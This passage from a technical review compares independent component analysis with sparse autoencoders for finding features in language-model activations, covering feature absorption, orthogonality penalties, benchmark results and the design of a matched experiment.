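| AbsTopK (signed latents) | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five steps | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

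The AbsTopK result for random atoms shows a stable dictionary with unstable codes, but the encoder caused the instability. When Nelson and colleagues used a separate sparse-coding algorithm with the same dictionaries, the overlap in active latents rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

On Pythia, the gain in stability came from signed latents. The penalty made the atoms closer to orthogonal, but the overlap in active latents fell from 0.63 to 0.53. The five-step encoder gave less overlap than ordinary TopK, despite its lower reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle.

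The penalty can also move the learned atoms away from the true ones. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the squared cosines between one atom and the others sum to about 0.10 on average. On the synthetic data with clustered atoms, the five-step SAE reconstructed the data well and its sum averaged 0.23, which suggests that the true atoms overlap by about that much. With the penalty and a one-layer encoder, the sum averaged 0.095 and the reconstruction was poor, so the learned atoms were probably too far apart.

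### Correlated features

Features of text are rarely independent, which breaks ICA's main assumption. Words about courts and words about contracts tend to appear in the same documents, so the features that represent them will often be active together. Suppose two one-sided latents each have the value 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 otherwise. Their correlation is only −0.01 if they are never active together, but 0.49 if each is active on half of the other's tokens.

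An ICA method that whitens the data returns uncorrelated outputs, so it can't recover these co-occurring features exactly. Rare features that exclude one another and signed features that share only a scale are much smaller problems.

Sparse dictionary learning can handle some kinds of correlation but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a common failure called feature absorption. An SAE might have one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The general latent sometimes stays inactive on "short" because the specific latent's atom has absorbed part of the general latent's atom.

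Training favours this because the wrong dictionary gives a sparser code, measured by either the number of active latents or the L1 norm. Let p and c be the atoms of the general and specific features, orthogonal and of unit length. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the data vectors are p and p + c. The true code for p + c has two active latents and an L1 norm of 2. The wrong dictionary, with atoms p and (p + c)/√2, needs only one active latent, with a value of 1.41.

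The true features also violate Nelson and colleagues' condition on supports. Any two supports that contain the specific feature also contain the general one, so the specific feature is never the only one they share. The absorbed codes don't have this problem, because their two latents are never active together. An SAE could therefore satisfy the condition, and match other SAEs, by learning the absorbed features.

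### Making the atoms nearly orthogonal

Miller and colleagues tried to restore one of the missing conditions by changing the language model as well as the SAE. They trained an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, further on mathematical problems, penalizing the squared inner products between atoms. Then they froze the atoms, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information at that layer passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. Twenty latents were active at a time.

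The model's accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems didn't change significantly. To test whether the features had become easier to control separately, Miller and colleagues replaced the latent for one male first name with the latent for another in 3,960 examples. The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. They found a similar improvement in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. This is good evidence that less overlap makes interventions more precise.

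It is weaker evidence about uniqueness. With 20 active latents, the coherence condition given earlier requires every pair of atoms to have an absolute cosine below 0.026. The Welch bound for this dictionary is 0.020, so a dictionary could meet the condition, but only narrowly. The penalty controls the sum of squared cosines, not the largest cosine, so it doesn't enforce the condition. Livezey and colleagues showed for overcomplete ICA that this sum can be at its minimum even when some directions are exact copies. The SAE with the strongest penalty also used only about two thirds as many latents as the one without a penalty, and a smaller set of atoms is easier to keep apart.

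Barez and colleagues claim more than the experiment shows when they write that this approach gives activations a unique feature representation that can be reliably recovered. Miller and colleagues didn't test whether different seeds produce the same features. They found that the features they examined kept the same index at every penalty strength, but all these SAEs started from the same trained SAE, so this doesn't show that independent runs would agree.

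Orthogonality also doesn't make the sources independent. Two atoms can be perpendicular even if their latents are always active together, which violates ICA's independence assumption. Fine-tuning also changes the model's activations. Even if the fine-tuned model's features were unique, they would belong to a model that had adapted to a chosen dictionary, and the original model's activations might still have several equally good decompositions.

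## What do ICA and sparse autoencoders find in the same language-model activations?

ICA and SAEs find related but mostly different directions in the same activations. In the most detailed comparison so far, a typical ICA component had a cosine similarity of a little over 0.4 with its nearest SAE atom, which is well above chance but not a close match. However, the SAEs were much larger than the ICA fits and were trained with different preprocessing, so the result doesn't show whether the methods agree when their objectives coincide.

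### ICA as a baseline in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared SAEs with ICA on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. It has 512 entries in this model, so ICA can have at most 512 components, whereas the SAEs had 1,024 latents. Because ICA converged slowly, they fitted it to only about 4 million vectors, while they typically trained the SAEs on 5 to 50 million.

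GPT-4 described each feature after seeing five text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, half of them chosen at random. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On average over 150 features per method, SAE latents scored far higher than ICA components in the early layers, about the same in layer 4, and only slightly higher in the last layer. ICA did better than the other baselines, which included PCA and random directions.

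The larger dictionary doesn't explain the SAEs' advantage, because SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well. Having most latents at zero on any given token doesn't explain it either, because the gap closed only slightly when Cunningham and colleagues kept just the largest few ICA scores for each token.

They suggested that ICA came second because it looks for heavy-tailed components, which tend to be easier to interpret. The evidence is weak. They report a correlation between kurtosis and interpretability of 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table.

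### Making FastICA converge

Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that such comparisons underestimated ICA, partly because the standard FastICA software often fails on language-model activations. They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million residual-stream vectors per layer. They also fitted it to the models' token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

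They first divided every activation vector by its length. Some tokens have extremely long vectors, and a vector 100 times as long as the others counts 10,000 times as much in the covariance matrix that FastICA uses for whitening.

Liu and Han also relaxed the stopping rule. FastICA normally stops only when every component has settled, so a few oscillating components can cause a whole layer to fail. When that happened, they accepted the layer if at least 95% of its components had settled, and marked the other components as unstable. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed.

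| Stopping rule | Raw activations | Activations scaled to unit length |
|---|---|---|
| All components settled | 2 | 8 |
| 95% settled, if the strict rule fails | 6 | 10 |

If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. This seems to have happened often in Gemma. Its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, but all 47 residual-stream components in a random sample are numbered 890 or lower. Most Gemma layers therefore probably have at most 1,152 components, half as many as complete ICA would have.

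### Are the components non-Gaussian and readable?

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of the activations along three kinds of direction. In all three models, the activations were nearly Gaussian along random directions, had heavier tails along SAE atoms, and had the heaviest tails along ICA directions.

The difference in kurtosis between random directions and SAE atoms is more informative than ICA's lead over SAEs, because ICA selects for non-Gaussianity while SAE training doesn't target kurtosis. The comparison also favours ICA because it uses ICA's filters but the SAEs' atoms. For example, suppose two independent Laplace sources have atoms with a cosine of 0.5. The correct filter recovers one source, which has an excess kurtosis of 3. Projecting onto that source's atom instead mixes in the other source and lowers the excess kurtosis to 2.04.

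To test whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han sampled 50 from each model. An annotator examined the texts with the strongest scores for each component, proposed a label and tested it on new sentences. One component in GPT-2 Small, labelled "After", scored −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" and +1.5 when "through" replaced "after".

| Confidence in the label | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Total |
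|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44 | 43 | 40 | 127 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| No clear label | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other six. Many labels describe single words, but others describe broader patterns, such as legal citations or discussion of immigration policy. These results show that most ICA components are readable, but not whether they are more or less readable than SAE latents, because the annotators didn't label those in the same way.

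The components without clear labels are often close to Gaussian. Ten of the 150 have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. Six of these have no clear label, three have a low-confidence label and one has a high-confidence label. They may be hard to label because ICA can't separate Gaussian sources, so the data barely constrain their individual directions, though FastICA still returns the requested number of components.

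All but one of the 150 components have positive excess kurtosis. So although FastICA can also find sub-Gaussian sources, here it mostly found the kind that ICA with a sparse prior is meant to find.

High-kurtosis components may also be easier to label because they often have simple triggers. Liu and Han measured how many tokens, counting back from the current one, they had to keep for a component to stay among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Many of these components respond to a single word or short phrase, which an annotator can spot quickly.

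### Probing and intervention

Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. In one, sparse probing, a simple classifier has to recognise a property of a text, such as whether a news article is about world affairs, from only a few features. Liu and Han split each ICA component into a positive and a negative feature so the classifier could use each separately.

Across feature budgets, ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma, it also did better than SAEs with smaller dictionaries, so shrinking an SAE's dictionary isn't enough to match ICA.

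The second test, targeted probe perturbation, measures how selectively one can remove information. It sets the features most closely linked to a class to zero and checks whether this affects that class's classifier more than the others. ICA did better than the public SAEs when the test removed few or a moderate number of features. With larger numbers, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better.

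According to the project's web page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, ICA's side effects grow when 500 features are removed because those features make up a large share of its components. In layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, ICA has 768 components, or 1,536 one-sided features, so 500 is about a third of them. The public SAE compared with ICA in that layer has at least 29,659 latents, so 500 is less than 2%.

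Whitening may explain part of ICA's performance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. The table gives averages over both models and several SAE sizes and sparsity levels.

| Measure | ReLU SAE | ReLU SAE, whitened | TopK SAE | TopK SAE, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
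| Targeted perturbation, 20 latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Whitening improved probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs but made reconstruction somewhat worse. It also greatly improved the perturbation score of ReLU SAEs, but the small gain for TopK SAEs wasn't statistically significant. Since ICA always whitens its data, a comparison with SAEs trained on unwhitened activations can't separate the effect of whitening from that of the ICA objective.

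The perturbation results warrant further caution because a 2026 audit by David Chanin found that this test can be sensitive to its settings, as Liu and Han acknowledge.

### How similar are the directions?

Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the atom in the same layer's public SAE that had the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. Here they correctly compared atoms with atoms. Most components had a moderately similar atom, some had a close match, and others had almost none. This pattern was similar across layers. The table gives the lowest, median and highest of these similarities among the components they sampled for annotation.

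| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Even random directions would show some similarity, because the search keeps only the closest of many atoms. The nearest of 30,000 random atoms in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.15, and the nearest of 16,384 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have one of about 0.09. The lowest values are therefore no better than chance. The medians are far above it, but a cosine of 0.44 still means the SAE atom accounts for only 19% of the ICA atom's squared length.

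The activations are consistent with this. For each of these nine ICA components, Liu and Han checked whether the nearest SAE latent was active on the token where the component had its strongest score. The latent was inactive for the three components with the lowest similarity and active for the other six.

### Why might the directions differ?

Dictionary size may explain why ICA and SAE atoms match only partly. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents can divide a broad topic into many specific features, while ICA has to describe it with a few components. For Gemma, the reduced number of ICA components would make this size difference even larger. If an ICA atom were an equal mixture of five perpendicular SAE atoms, its cosine with each would be 1/√5, or about 0.45, close to the observed medians. In a GPT-2 Small example about visiting a bank, several ICA components responded across related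 words such as "deposit" and "cash", while most of the selected SAE latents peaked on one token or a short span. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether a few SAE atoms together can reconstruct each ICA atom, instead of matching it to one.

Comparing ICA and SAE atoms by absolute cosine ignores sign flips. But one ICA component can have unrelated meanings on its positive and negative sides, which an SAE would represent with two latents. If those latents had perpendicular unit atoms p and q, and the ICA atom were (p − q)/√2, its absolute cosine with each would be about 0.71.

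**Whitening and scaling.** Whitening changes which errors matter most to an SAE, and scaling every vector to unit length changes the data themselves. If x = As, then

x/‖x‖ = A(s/‖x‖)

so the atoms stay the same, but all the sources for a token now share the factor 1/‖x‖. This makes them dependent. With orthonormal atoms, for example, the squares of the scaled sources always add up to 1. If the activations also contain a constant offset d, scaling turns it into d/‖x‖, which varies between tokens and can look like another source.

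As earlier sections showed, the SAE's loss and one-step encoder can make its best atoms differ from ICA's, even when both methods use the same number of sources and the same preprocessing.

Imperfect optimisation may explain some of the low overlap. Some ICA components hadn't converged when the algorithm stopped, and nearly Gaussian ones may have no well-determined direction. Two of the three components with the lowest SAE similarity have an excess kurtosis of only 0.5 and 1.0. SAEs also vary between runs, but this probably isn't the main cause. Nelson and colleagues found that matched atoms from different SAE runs were much more similar than the ICA components and SAE atoms are here, although they used different models and SAEs from the ICA comparison.

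### What would a matched experiment look like?

The existing comparison can show that ICA and SAEs find some of the same directions and that ICA components are useful in their own right. It can't test the formal equivalence between ICA and sparse dictionary learning, because a complete ICA fit and a much larger SAE estimate different models. Partial overlap between their directions is therefore compatible with the equivalence, and even a close match wouldn't prove it.

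Similar benchmark scores wouldn't prove it either. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) cites earlier work in which language-model SAEs with fixed random atoms scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on common interpretability measures.

A matched experiment on one layer of GPT-2 Small would use the same centred and whitened activations for both methods. If one method's activations were scaled to unit length, the other's would be too. The SAE would have 768 signed latents and orthonormal atoms, which is the design described earlier as closest to complete ICA. ICA would have 768 orthogonal filters and the matching Huber prior. The SAE's squared error would also have to be measured in the whitened coordinates. Sarawatula and Klindt undid the whitening before measuring it, so their SAEs don't meet this condition.

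With these settings, both methods assign the same loss to every dictionary, up to a constant, so any disagreement must come from optimisation. Researchers could run each method from several random starts, pair the atoms one to one, and compare the similarity between methods with the similarity between runs of the same method. They could also start each algorithm from the other's solution. If neither algorithm moves from its starting point, the two solutions are probably different local minima. For nearly Gaussian components, comparing the subspaces they span would make more sense than comparing their individual directions.

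The next step would be to remove the matching conditions one at a time, by using one-sided latents, allowing non-orthogonal atoms, omitting the whitening, and then increasing the number of latents. The change that causes the largest drop in similarity would identify the main source of disagreement. Repeating the experiment on synthetic data with known atoms would also show which method's estimates move away from those atoms.

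Nobody appears to have published such an experiment by late 2026, although a less prominent study may exist. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) came closer to matching the dictionary sizes. They applied ICA, SAEs and other methods to text classifiers based on DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3-8B, and tried between 3 and 500 components for each method. They then tested how well GPT-4o-mini could predict the classifiers' decisions when given explanations based on these components.

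In a comparison by Poché and colleagues, ICA and SAEs tied for second place overall, behind non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds non-negative data from non-negative parts. But they chose the best number of components separately for each method, so ICA and the SAEs may have had different numbers of components. They also measured how useful the explanations were and did not test whether the methods found the same directions.

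Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method with much unused potential. Better benchmark scores could help settle this, but showing how closely SAE training follows ICA in practice requires comparing the directions the two methods find under matched settings.
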